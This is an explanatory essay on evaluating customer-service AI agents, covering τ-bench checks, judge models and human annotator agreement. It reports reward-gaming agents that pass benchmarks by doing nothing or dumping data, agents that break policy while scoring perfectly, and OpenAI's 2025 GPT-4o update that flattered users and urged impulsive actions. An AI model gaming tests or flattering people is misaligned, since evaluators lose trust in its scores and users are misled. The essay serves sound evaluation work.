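The score is r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 if the databases match, r_output is 1 if every required string is present, and each is otherwise 0. A run must therefore pass both checks to score 1.

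In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to hear both amounts. The target state contains the return and no other change, and the required strings are "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up any number of orders and phrase its messages in any way.

This design needs tasks with only one right outcome. If the instruction doesn't say which card the customer wants to use, the simulated customer may pick a different one each time, and correct runs will end in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task with an agent, read the conversation, clarified the instruction and repeated this until they saw no ambiguity. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with low success rates. They describe this as accepting slow,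 careful annotation in exchange for fast evaluation later.

They also warned that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent might issue a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the correct state. In Howden's terms, the check is a necessity oracle, although the benchmark counts every 1 as a success.

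### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench's airline policy has a rule much like the one in the refund example: customers can't cancel a basic economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking it. When the agent should refuse, the list of correct changes is empty and the target state is the initial database. An assistant that refuses and gives the right reason passes. So does one that claims the flight has already left, and so does one that never answers.

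Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran τ-bench with an agent that ends every conversation immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out, had scored about 35% on the airline tasks. Repeating the tests doesn't expose the do-nothing agent, because it gets the same result on a given task every time. Its pass^k (the probability of passing all of k runs) on the airline tasks is therefore 38% for any k.

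Requiring certain strings in the replies rules out silence, but an agent can still pass some of these checks by flooding the user with data. Zhu and colleagues built a second agent that outputs all the data it can get. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. It passed only one more airline task and about four more retail tasks than an agent that says nothing, because few tasks combine an unchanged database with a required string. Some of the strings are also trivial. One is "4", which an agent could easily produce by accident.

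Despite these results, the check is useful for the refund test, because it fails an assistant that wrongly grants the refund, which is the error the airline most wants to catch. But it gives the same result for a good refusal and for no service at all. If most of an airline's tests are requests that the assistant should refuse, a new version could score higher just because it has become more reluctant to act.

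Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the scores of trivial agents next to those of real agents. A team can do the same for its own tests with little extra work. Any test that the silent agent passes needs a second check, or at least a partner test in which the assistant has to act. For the refund request, the partner test uses a ticket bought this morning, and its target state includes a refund.

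### Errors in the target state

A final-state check is only as good as its target state, and people make mistakes when they write target states. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) reviewed every task in τ-bench by hand. In one airline task, the target state included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows such a certificate only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, which this customer didn't want to do. An agent could therefore pass only by issuing the certificate against the policy.

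Other target states were too narrow. One accepted a new booking with no bags but rejected the same booking with three free bags, although both complied with the policy. Many instructions were still ambiguous despite the repeated trial runs. Cuadron and colleagues found too little detail in 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones. For example, a customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the target state allows only one.

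They estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They then corrected the tasks and ran three models on both versions of the airline set.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49% | 59% |

GPT-5 came last on the original tasks but first after their errors were corrected, so an airline that used the original tasks to choose a model would have rejected it.

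A Princeton project that measures the reliability of agents took a simpler approach and discarded the doubtful tasks. The cleaned-up airline set has 26 of the original 50 tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page. The other 24 had errors. Some target states contained values of the wrong type or the wrong passenger's details. Others contradicted the policy, for example by canceling a flight that the agent was not allowed to cancel. Some tasks were ambiguous, and some referred to dates in the past, which made the requested action impossible. The highest accuracy that Princeton HAL lists is 59% on the full set and 83% on the 26 tasks.

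Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, published a new release with corrections in March 2026. In its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, Sierra credits Amazon's audit and proposals from outside contributors, including Anthropic. EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, a guide to running the release, reports more than 75 task fixes.

τ-bench's target states received more care than most companies could give theirs, yet nearly half of the airline tasks still had problems. When an agent fails a final-state check, a developer should therefore look for errors in the target state as well as in the agent.

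### Testing the corrected tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the official checks after these corrections. For each of 146 airline and banking tasks, they used the task's own correct actions to build runs whose verdict they knew in advance. One run did nothing. Some were near-misses, which skipped a step or got one value slightly wrong. Others were correct but included something harmless, such as an extra lookup.

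On 89 tasks, the official check gave the right verdict on every run. On another 33, it rejected the run that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss. It caught only 53% of the near-misses on these tasks, on average. The remaining 24 were all airline tasks whose correct outcome is an unchanged database. A run that did nothing passed the database comparison on all 24 and got full marks on 23. The official check never rejected a correct run that included a harmless addition.

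The corrections therefore didn't stop the silent agent from passing tasks. Zhu and colleagues' 38% corresponds to 19 airline tasks, so the number it passes seems to have grown. Correcting a target state can itself increase that number. Without the $150 certificate, for instance, the right outcome for the delayed flight is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing will pass.

### Required calls and statements

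One way to catch the silent agent is to check for some of the steps it should have taken. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of the benchmark for a British government testing tool, checks each airline task for the required tool calls and information. It also uses a language model to assess whether the agent met goals written in plain language. In the official version that Zhang and colleagues examined, no task counts such an assessment toward its score.

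For the refund request, the developer could require a call that looks up the customer's booking. The silent agent would fail, and so would an assistant that refuses without checking the fare. The developer could also require the string "24 hours" in a reply. This would catch some replies that give a wrong reason, such as that the flight has already left.

Both additions have drawbacks. A required call can cause false alarms if the agent can get the same information from another tool. A required string brings back the problems of text comparison, because a false reply can contain it, as "You have 24 hours from now to claim your refund" does. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for string searches therefore covers negation, guessing and agents that list every possible answer.

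The tools in the test environment can also have less obvious bugs. Inspect Evals found that one banking tool in the original benchmark, for reporting errors in interest payments, silently failed to save anything because the database had no table for such reports. This didn't affect any scores because the same code produced both the target state and the actual state, so the report was missing from both.

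Suppose the airline's refund tool has the same fault and a customer is entitled to a refund. The agent calls the tool, the database doesn't change, and the test passes because the program built the target state with the same broken tool. A target state written by hand would reveal the fault. The pass counts as a missed failure only if the tool is part of the system under test.

### Generating a checker for each task

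Writing a target state and a list of required steps for every test takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues' Veritas gives this work to a coding agent, a language model that can read files and write programs. The agent receives the task, the available tools and the initial database, but no reference solution or record of a run. It writes a short program that later takes the conversation, along with the database from before and after the conversation, and returns pass or fail.

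Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent. The first is a list of the evidence that the checker will have when it runs, with rules for using it. The second is a library of rules that tasks often leave unstated, including 77 for airlines. The third is nine principles for writing checkers. For example, a checker must fail a run that does nothing and pass a correct run even if it takes an unexpected form.

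Under the rules on evidence, the checker must judge a requirement by comparing the two databases whenever that comparison can settle it, regardless of what was said in the conversation. It uses the conversation only for requirements that the comparison can't settle. Zhang and colleagues added this rule after they saw generated checkers pass runs in which the dialogue contradicted the database.

The rule made a difference in a banking task where the agent had to verify a customer's identity and record the verification. Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and deleted the call that makes the record. A checker that the same coding agent wrote without the additions still passed the run, because the agent had asked for a date of birth and the customer had given one. The Veritas checker looked for a new entry in the verification history, found none and failed the run. The official check also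 failed it.

To compare generated checkers with the official ones, Zhang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of runs on which the two verdicts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a third of the runs should pass and the checker also passes a third. The two verdicts would then agree by chance on 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9 of the runs, and a κ of 0.79 would mean they agree on about 91%.

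On 58 tasks from the benchmark, Veritas scored 0.79. The best of seven ordinary coding agents, all using the same language model, scored 0.73, and the worst scored 0.16. The 0.06 lead over the best agent is not convincing evidence that Veritas is better, because two runs of that agent differed by 0.08, and giving it Veritas's three additions lowered its score to 0.69. Zhang and colleagues also used these same tasks when designing Veritas. The choice of coding agent clearly matters, since the best and worst of the seven differed by 0.57.

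The figure of 0.79 also has little bearing on the refund request. Zhang and colleagues used only tasks on which the official check was correct for every run they built. This excluded all 24 airline tasks in which the right outcome is an unchanged database. Only 11 of the 58 remaining tasks were about airlines.

Generated checkers err mostly by rejecting correct runs. In one airline task, a customer with silver membership books a basic economy ticket and asks to use her full free baggage allowance. An ordinary coding agent found no bags on any basic economy booking in the database and concluded that the allowance was zero. Its checker then failed a run that had correctly booked one free bag. With Veritas's additions, the same agent found a related rule in the library and inferred the right allowance.

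Neither checker's author had seen the airline's policy, which states the allowance. An airline that generates checkers for its own assistant can avoid such guesswork by supplying the policy. More information doesn't always help, though. κ fell to 0.25 when Zhang and colleagues kept the evidence list and the rule library but removed the nine principles, because the coding agent added more conditions and its checkers rejected more correct runs.

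### Expectations that leave no trace in the database

A database records only some of what a developer expects of an assistant. For the refund request, the expectations divide as follows:

| Expectation | Where a program can observe it |
|---|---|
| The booking is unchanged | Database |
| The customer got no voucher instead | Database, if the comparison covers the whole account |
| The assistant looked up the fare | Log of tool calls |
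| The assistant didn't falsely promise a refund | Conversation, together with the database |
| The assistant gave the right reason | Conversation, together with the policy and booking |
| The assistant was polite | Conversation |

A check of the final state also misses actions an agent takes and then undoes, and anything it only reads. For example, an assistant that opens a stranger's booking before correctly refusing a request leaves the database unchanged. In Cuadron and colleagues' data, calls that change the database made up only about 14% to 18% of an agent's steps.

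Several groups have looked for violations that the official scores miss. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 read each conversation along with the policy and the tool calls. GPT-5 checked, among other things, whether the agent described the policy correctly, whether it had done what it claimed, and whether the prices and dates it gave came from the database. It found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of the runs that had passed the official check.

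*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports violations in 123 of 164 runs by one open model and 151 of 163 by another on the corrected benchmark. These figures include runs that failed the official check, so they don't show how many violations the check missed.

It is harder to judge how serious the hidden violations are. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline customer who booked some flights by mistake. The agent canceled the right two reservations and got a perfect score. The paper's checker, which extracts rules from the agent's instructions and uses language models to check whether it followed them, still found several violations. The agent had called a tool and written to the customer in the same message, which the policy doesn't allow, and had remarked that the itinerary "now makes more sense", which counted as a subjective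 comment. Most airlines would probably not withdraw an assistant over these violations. Telling a customer that a flight has left when it hasn't is much worse, but a count of runs with at least one violation doesn't distinguish between the two.

The official checks don't cover politeness. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, which announces the benchmark's second version, mentions scoring conversations for being smooth, polite and efficient only as future work.

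A developer can make some expectations checkable in the database by having the assistant record more. The banking tasks do this with identity checks. An airline could make its assistant enter a reason code for every refusal, and a program could check that the code in the refund test means "more than 24 hours after purchase". This would catch an assistant that refuses for the wrong reason and records that reason, but not one that enters the right code and then tells the customer that Friday's flight has already left.

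## Having a person or a model judge the conversation

An assistant can record the right reason for a refusal and still leave the customer unsure whether the money is coming. Whether a reply is relevant, clear or usable depends on the reader. If most customers misunderstand a refusal, it is unclear, even if it matches an approved wording and the database record is correct. The most direct way to find out whether a reply has these qualities is to show people the conversation and ask them.

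People can also report problems that nobody told them to look for. Someone checking only whether the refusal is polite will probably still notice that the assistant got the customer's name wrong.

### Replies that stop a conversation

Researchers have studied this kind of judgment most closely for dialogue breakdowns, points where a user can't go on with the conversation. This definition depends on the user's difficulty, so researchers have to ask people where breakdowns occur.

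Higashinaka, Mizukami and colleagues (2015), in *Fatal or not?*, collected 1,146 Japanese chats between 116 people and a text chatbot. Twenty-four annotators read 100 of the chats and gave each chatbot reply one of three labels. A reply was "not a breakdown" if the conversation was easy to continue, a "possible breakdown" if it was difficult to continue smoothly, and a "breakdown" if it was difficult to continue at all. Annotators could add a comment about what was wrong.

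A clustering program sorted the 1,511 comments on breakdowns into 17 types of error. Higashinaka and colleagues then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each type was associated with the number of breakdown votes. Apart from a vague cluster about general quality, the highest values were for replies that the annotators couldn't understand (0.38), replies that ignored the user's question (0.37) and replies with no clear intention (0.36). Atefi and Alipour use these three types as their categories of breakdown. Contradictions scored only 0.14, and unnatural expressions 0.02.

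None of the 17 types covers a reply that is fluent and relevant but false, such as telling the refund customer that the flight has already left. The list came from casual chat, where the system had no task to perform. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) extended a later version of the list with nine types for task-oriented systems, including failure to perform the task and failure to recognize a request that the system can't handle.

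### How much annotators disagree

The votes on four replies from a single chat show how far people can differ.

| Chatbot's reply | Not a breakdown | Possible breakdown | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a favorite movie genre after a remark about the heat | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| "Yes, yes" when asked whether it knows Friday night's movie | 4 | 11 | 9 |
| "That's good" when the user hasn't heard of the movie | 3 | 10 | 11 |
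| "I see" when the user tells it to get some rest | 10 | 9 | 5 |

Atefi and Alipour give the reply about movie genres as an example of a breakdown, but 20 of the 24 annotators found the conversation easy to continue after it.

Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two people, was 0.28 across all the replies in the 100 chats. Merging the two breakdown labels raised it to 0.40.

*The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge* (Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues) describes an October 2015 competition in which six teams wrote programs to predict such labels. For the test data, 30 members of the public labeled each reply, and agreement fell to a kappa of 0.20. The organizers thought this was probably because the earlier annotators were researchers, who have some idea of how a chatbot behaves. The public also used one of the two breakdown labels 63% of the time, compared with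 41% for the researchers. The two groups read different chats, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an airline that asks its own chatbot team to judge replies may get more favorable judgments than its customers would give.

Because the annotators disagreed so much, the organizers used two kinds of score rather than rely on a single correct label. One kind used the most common label if its share of the votes was above a threshold, and "not a breakdown" otherwise. The other compared the predicted distribution of votes with the real one. With a threshold of one half, "Yes, yes" counts as not a breakdown, because no label won more than half the votes. But 20 of the 24 annotators saw a problem with it, so merging the two breakdown labels makes it a clear breakdown. DSTC6's *Dialogue Breakdown Detection*, the page for the 2017 challenge, lists both kinds of score again, for English as well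 as Japanese chats.

Customer service has the same difficulty. *DCH-2* (2021), a collection of helpdesk dialogues, used 19 or 20 annotators for each dialogue and found that their agreement was not high. For example, when a helpdesk promised to fix a software bug in the next version, some annotators found this acceptable and others didn't. *DCH-2* therefore keeps the whole distribution of votes.

Careful annotators can still have low agreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), five people rated each of about 30,000 replies, with some random replies and some rephrased versions of what a human had written mixed in. The rephrased replies got the highest marks and the random ones the lowest, so people can evidently tell very good replies from very bad ones. They differ mostly about the cases in between.

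For those cases, the "correct" verdict depends partly on whom the tester asks and how the tester counts the votes. Narrower questions can help, since people who disagree about whether a refusal is satisfactory will rarely disagree about whether it mentions the 24-hour limit. But even questions of fact can be hard to settle. In *VISTA* (2025), annotators who checked factual claims in dialogues disagreed with the original datasets' labels in 26.4% of turns, mostly because they considered a statement impossible to verify.

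### What a judge model reads

People are also slow to judge conversations. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that an annotator needed about 24 to 36 minutes to assess one customer-service conversation, or a full working day to assess 10 to 15. At that rate, one person would need 67 to 100 working days to assess 1,000 refund conversations.

A judge model (a language model that reads a conversation and returns a verdict) can judge conversations after every change to the software. It can accept a refusal in any wording, so it needs no list of approved refusals. It also reads the whole conversation, so it can detect that the assistant's last message contradicts its first.

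The judge's instructions can be short. In *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025) gave their judges a definition of breakdown, the conversation so far and the latest reply, and asked for a decision, an explanation and a confidence score. When the judge had to decide first, its explanations were often overconfident. Asking for the explanation first led to better decisions.

For the refund test, a definition of breakdown isn't enough. The judge also needs to know what the assistant should have done. Whether the developer writes the criteria or another program derives them from the policy, the judge's inputs could look like this:

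| Input | Content for the refund test |
|---|---|
| Goal | The customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket bought three weeks ago. The policy allows refunds only within 24 hours of purchase. |
| Success criteria | The assistant clearly refuses the refund. It explains that the 24-hour period is over. It keeps to the refusal when the customer mentions a sick mother. |
| Failure criteria | The assistant promises or issues a refund or voucher. It gives a false reason. It changes the booking. |
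| Transcript | Every message in order, with all tool calls and their results |

The judge answers yes or no for each criterion. The run passes if the judge finds that all the success criteria hold and none of the failure criteria do. If the conversation ends before the assistant has answered the request, the verdict can be inconclusive.

The tool calls let the judge compare what the assistant said with what it did. The final-state check is still the better oracle for the booking, so the judge is most useful for assessing the refusal and the reason.

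### A yes-or-no answer or a score

A developer could instead ask the judge to rate the whole conversation from 1 to 10, but someone then has to decide what a 6 means and which score is high enough to pass. The judge might give a 7 to a warm, clear refusal with a false reason and a 6 to a curt but correct one, in which case no pass mark would fail the first and pass the second.

Subasic and colleagues tried several ways of asking people whether a reply was reasonable. In paid pilot studies, annotators struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. They seemed to treat reasonableness as something a reply either has or lacks, so the final version asked for a yes or no.

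Ratings of style can be especially unreliable. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), two annotators rated 12 practice conversations for medical students from 1 to 5. Their agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.13 for naturalness, −0.13 for fluency and −0.04 for coherence. A judge model can hardly match human ratings that differ this much. On the checklist from the students' clinical exam, the judge's agreement with human evaluators was 0.41 over 67 recorded dialogues, and 0.85 for exam stations with only a patient and no documents.

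Mayr and colleagues had GPT-4o rate whole dialogues from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a correlation with human ratings of 0.68 for casual chat but only 0.22 to 0.27 for three sets of task-oriented dialogues, which are closer to the refund test. They had already adjusted the instructions because the model's ratings were too high in early trials.

A score can still help track trends. If the average rating for politeness drops from 8 to 6 after an update, someone should find out why, even if every conversation still passes. But a quality score can't replace a check that the assistant completed the task. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents with a large set of tools, ranking the agents by dialogue quality gave a very different order from ranking them by completed tasks (a correlation of 0.23).

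### How often judge models agree with people

The best earlier program matched the annotators' majority on 77.9% of replies in the English data from the fifth breakdown challenge. Ghassel and colleagues reached 84.0% by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, four worked examples. More elaborate prompts reached 85.5% in English and 89.0% in Japanese, but they were tested on only a random tenth of the data.

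Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o scored 81% on the English data with the short instructions from Ghassel and colleagues, but 65% when Mayr and colleagues ran it on the challenge's English data with an earlier prompt from the same group. Adding a list of error types raised this only to 67%, although it cut the share of breakdowns that the judge missed from 27% to 18%. The judge was much worse at identifying the type of error. On Japanese replies with known breakdowns, at least one of the error types it named matched the annotators' in only 53% of cases, so a correct fail verdict may come with a wrong diagnosis.

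The same prompting methods did less well on customer-service phone calls. These calls were labeled by whether the customer hung up or asked to be transferred, and the judges were given only intents and entities, to protect the callers' privacy. The best accuracy was 77.7%. About a third of the calls ended badly, so a judge that always predicted a good ending would have scored around 67%.

More recent benchmarks use newer judges and a wider range of questions. *NC-Bench* (2026) tests whether a reply is an acceptable conversational move, such as repeating something when the user asks for it again. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) grades replies in spoken conversations against written rubrics. *MP-Bench* (2026) tests whether a voice agent behaves appropriately in a group discussion. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) compares pairs of conversations by how satisfying the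 user would find them. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge models and people for these benchmarks and *ToolTurns*.

| What the judge decided | Source | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply was an acceptable move | *NC-Bench* | 0.90 |
| Whether the reply met a written rubric | *Audio MultiChallenge* | 0.77 to 0.87, depending on the judge |
| Whether the agent completed the task | *ToolTurns* | 0.68 |
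| Whether behavior in a group was appropriate | *MP-Bench* | 0.65 |
| How good the dialogue was in five respects | *ToolTurns* | 0.53 (weighted by size of disagreement) |
| Which conversation was more satisfying | *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | 0.34 |

Agreement tends to be lower when the question is more a matter of opinion. The studies differ in their judges, conversations and annotators, so the order of the rows is only a rough guide. The two *ToolTurns* figures, which come from the same study, fit the pattern. The top figure is based on only 60 replies and one annotator.

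The refund criteria mostly resemble the first three rows. "It explains that the 24-hour period is over" is a written rubric that a reply either meets or doesn't. If the airline also wants to know whether the refusal was as pleasant as it could have been, its results will probably be more like those in the last two rows.

The figure of 0.34 looks better when compared with how well people agreed with each other. Two people shown the same pair of conversations gave the same answer only 47% of the time (a kappa of 0.19), whereas people and judges gave the same answer 59% of the time. The judge therefore predicted one person's choice better than another person did. The study's two judge models agreed with each other on 74% of pairs, and on those pairs, leaving out ties, they matched people's choices 83% of the time. A tester could therefore run two judges and have people read only the conversations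 on which the judges disagree.

People still do better than models on other tasks. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) looked for where participants in technical-help chats misunderstood each other. Its two most consistent annotators agreed with each other significantly more than any of the models agreed with the human labels.

Raw agreement percentages can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose the airline's assistant handles 95 of 100 refund requests correctly, and a judge passes all 100. The judge agrees with a perfect human reader 95% of the time but misses all five failures, and its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, the judge gave one system exactly the same rating as people did in 86.7% of cases, but kappa was only 0.19 because people gave nearly every dialogue a high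 rating. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with one of its authors in 74 of 80 cases. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance or whether a second person would have agreed with the author.

### Where judges lean

A judge can also err consistently in one direction. Singh and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human annotators on 242 retail and telecom conversations. Both models scored user experience about twice as high as the annotators did. The three annotators gave similar scores for user experience, so the gap doesn't depend on which annotator is taken as the standard.

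The judges were usually more generous than the human annotator about whether the agent had achieved the customer's goal after a speech-recognition error. Their scores were roughly 1.5 to 2.6 times the human score in retail and 4 to 9 times in telecom. But those human scores came from one annotator, and the annotators disagreed. In one retail condition, the three annotators gave 0.20, 0.65 and 0.26, while the judges' scores work out at about 0.44 and 0.30, which is too strict compared with the second annotator.

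For the safety of irreversible actions, the human scores were 4 to 6 times the judges' scores in telecom and 1.2 to 1.8 times in retail. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that people recorded many more safety events than the judges did. A refund is irreversible, which is another reason to check it in the database. All these ratios compare averages over many conversations, so they don't show how often a judge was wrong about a particular conversation.

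Singh and colleagues also cite earlier evidence of position bias, a tendency to favor a reply because of where it appears in a comparison. The refund test avoids this bias because the judge reads only one conversation at a time. Self-enhancement bias, a judge's preference for its own output, is harder to rule out. *Audio MultiChallenge* addresses it by not using any model under test as a judge. An airline can likewise choose a judge from a different company than the one that supplies its assistant's model.

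### Checking one judge with four others

If a judge produces thousands of verdicts, checking even a sample by hand takes a long time. In *RAG-TESTER*, Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026) used other models to check the verdicts. Their tool tests systems that answer questions from documents. A language model writes questions and expected answers, the system under test answers the questions, and a small judge model, GPT-4.1 Nano, compares the system's answers with the expected ones.

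The judge rates each answer on five criteria: relevance, completeness, clarity, the presence of keywords, and faithfulness to the expected answer and the source. Each rating is true (1), partial (0.5) or false (0). An answer passes if its average is at least 0.5 and its faithfulness is not rated false.

This rule can let serious errors through. Suppose the airline's assistant correctly refuses the refund but says the flight has already left. A judge might call this partially faithful because the refusal is right. If the judge also rates completeness and keywords as partial and the other two criteria as true, the average is (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.7, and the reply passes. With separate yes-or-no criteria, the false reason alone would make the reply fail.

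The tool and a simpler version of it reported 41,926 failures in total. Maiztegui and colleagues sampled 382 of them and had four larger models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B) reassess them. A majority of these models confirmed 302 failures and rejected 74. There was no clear majority on the other six, which the researchers reviewed by hand and counted as real failures. By this standard, the judge's fail verdicts were right in 308 of 382 cases, or 80.6%.

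If the sample is representative, about 8,100 of the 41,926 reported failures were false alarms. The main result is that the full tool found 1,340 more failures than the simpler version, and false alarms could account for some of that difference. The sample combined failures from both versions, so it can't show whether one produced more false alarms than the other.

A check like this is good at exposing careless mistakes by a small judge, since four larger models are unlikely to make the same ones. It is much weaker against errors that all the models share, including those that come from the expected answer. One question in the study asked for the "key financial figures" of conservation work in New Mexico. The system gave the amounts spent on water for livestock and on clearing brush, while the expected answer gave the totals for two government programs. At least the amount for livestock water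 was in the document, so the question arguably had more than one right answer. A larger model that compares the reply with the same expected answer will probably mark the reply wrong too.

The sample also contained only answers that the judge had failed. Nobody rechecked the roughly 102,000 it passed, so the study can't show how many failures the judge missed. For an airline, missed failures are likely to be more serious than false alarms.

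One way to measure missed failures is to give the judge conversations with known errors. *RankJudge* (2026) generates such tests automatically by planting errors of chosen types in multi-turn conversations based on documents. Nobody has to label the results, because the location of each error is already known. The airline could give the judge the same altered refusals that it would use to test a similarity score, and count how many it passes. This method tests only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

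### An update that passed its evaluations

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with a problem that OpenAI's evaluations didn't cover. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

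Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said that its behavior felt slightly off.

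OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

People's judgments were on both sides of this decision, since the users in the trial preferred the version that OpenAI later withdrew. Their reactions were also not fully independent of how the company had trained the model. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped to cause the problem. The trial counted the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in it.

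The expert testers came closer, but their warning was vague. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A good warning is also easier to recognize in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from this case how reliable such impressions are. Still, the case shows that people reading freely can pick up a problem that no test covers, since OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy at the time. OpenAI has since said that it will add one and will block launches over concerns of this kind even when the metrics look good.

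The criteria for the refund test have a similar gap. Suppose the assistant refuses the refund, gives the right reason and leaves the booking alone, but also tells the angry customer that the airline is robbing them and that they should dispute the charge with their bank. This response meets all the success criteria and none of the failure criteria, so a judge that follows its instructions will pass it. A person who reads a few transcripts would probably notice the problem, and the developer could then add a criterion for the judge to use in all later runs.

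## Can the expected behavior be written down in advance?

Before launch, nobody at the airline would think to specify that the assistant must not tell customers to dispute the charge with their bank. Testers disagree about what to conclude from such cases.

One camp holds that a test without a prior specification tests nothing. A verdict depends on comparing what the system did with what it should have done, and if the tester infers the expected behavior from the actual behavior, the two will match whatever the system does. On this view, the bank example only shows that the specification was incomplete, and the earlier passes were not evidence about this behavior. Writing the rule first also commits the tester to it, so someone who wrote "24 hours" can't decide, after reading a warm and well-phrased reply, that 48 hours is fine too.

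The other camp holds that developers learn what they expect by reading replies. The airline's refund policy may not specify whether the assistant should acknowledge the sick mother, suggest a paid change of date, or keep repeating the refusal. Most people have no opinion on these points until they come up in a reply. A specification written in advance covers the failures someone imagined, which may not be the ones the assistant produces.

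### What a verdict rests on

Part of the dispute comes from confusing how an oracle computes its verdict with what gives the verdict its authority, meaning whatever a tester would cite to defend a pass or a fail. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) separates the two. Suppose two judge models both fail the assistant for granting the refund, but one was given the airline's fare rules and the other was asked only whether the reply was good. If a manager challenges the verdicts, a tester can defend the first by citing the rule, but can defend the second only by saying that the model rated the reply as bad.

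Mughal and Bilal distinguish seven sources of authority and assign a main source to each of the 83 studies they reviewed. The examples in the table apply these categories to the refund test.

| Source of authority | What a tester could point to in the refund test | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The airline's written 24-hour rule | 35 |
| Current implementation | What the assistant does now, or the tests it already has | 17 |
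| Model's own knowledge | What the judge model learned about refunds in training | 17 |
| Human criteria | A reviewer's decision about this conversation | 7 |
| Separate implementation | Another assistant built for the same job | 5 |
| Prior version | What last month's assistant did | 2 |
| Intrinsic failure | A crash or an empty reply, which is wrong in any program | 0 |

Just over half of the studies (42 of 83) reached their verdicts without a specification. Mughal and Bilal estimate that their search missed about four eligible studies. If all four used specifications, the share without one would fall to just under half.

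The review covers language models that test other software and excludes studies in which a language model is the system being tested, so applying it to conversations is an extension. The seven categories carry over easily, but the proportions may not. Ordinary code often has no written description of what it should do, whereas a customer-service agent usually has a policy in its prompt. But seven of the 17 studies that relied on the model's own knowledge tested interactive or visual systems, such as mobile apps, which lack an executable specification. Conversations have the same problem in situations the policy doesn't cover.

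Mughal and Bilal argue that the source limits how far to trust a verdict, but this claim is conceptual and they didn't test it. They also accept that a defective specification can be worse than a well-checked program. The τ-bench target states that contradicted the airline's own policy are an example of such a defect.

A judge may also ignore the specification it receives. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criteria for 1,000 health conversations without changing the replies. A judge that follows the criteria should reverse its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of the pairs and LLaMA in 32.2%. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been exact opposites, but that probably doesn't explain such low rates. An airline can run the same check by telling its judge that the policy allows refunds for 30 days. The judge should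 then fail the assistant for refusing to refund a ticket bought three weeks ago.

Tests can be weak even when the specification is correct. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave language models explicit descriptions of the intended behavior, along with inputs that triggered the faults, but the resulting test suites detected at most about 30% of faults. The study excluded easy faults, so the detection rate for ordinary ones is probably higher.

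A test can also be wrong because it requires more than the specification does. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program. A test that requires records with equal keys to stay in a particular order fails programs that meet the specification. A refund test that fails every refusal without an apology has the same flaw, unless the airline requires its assistant to apologize.

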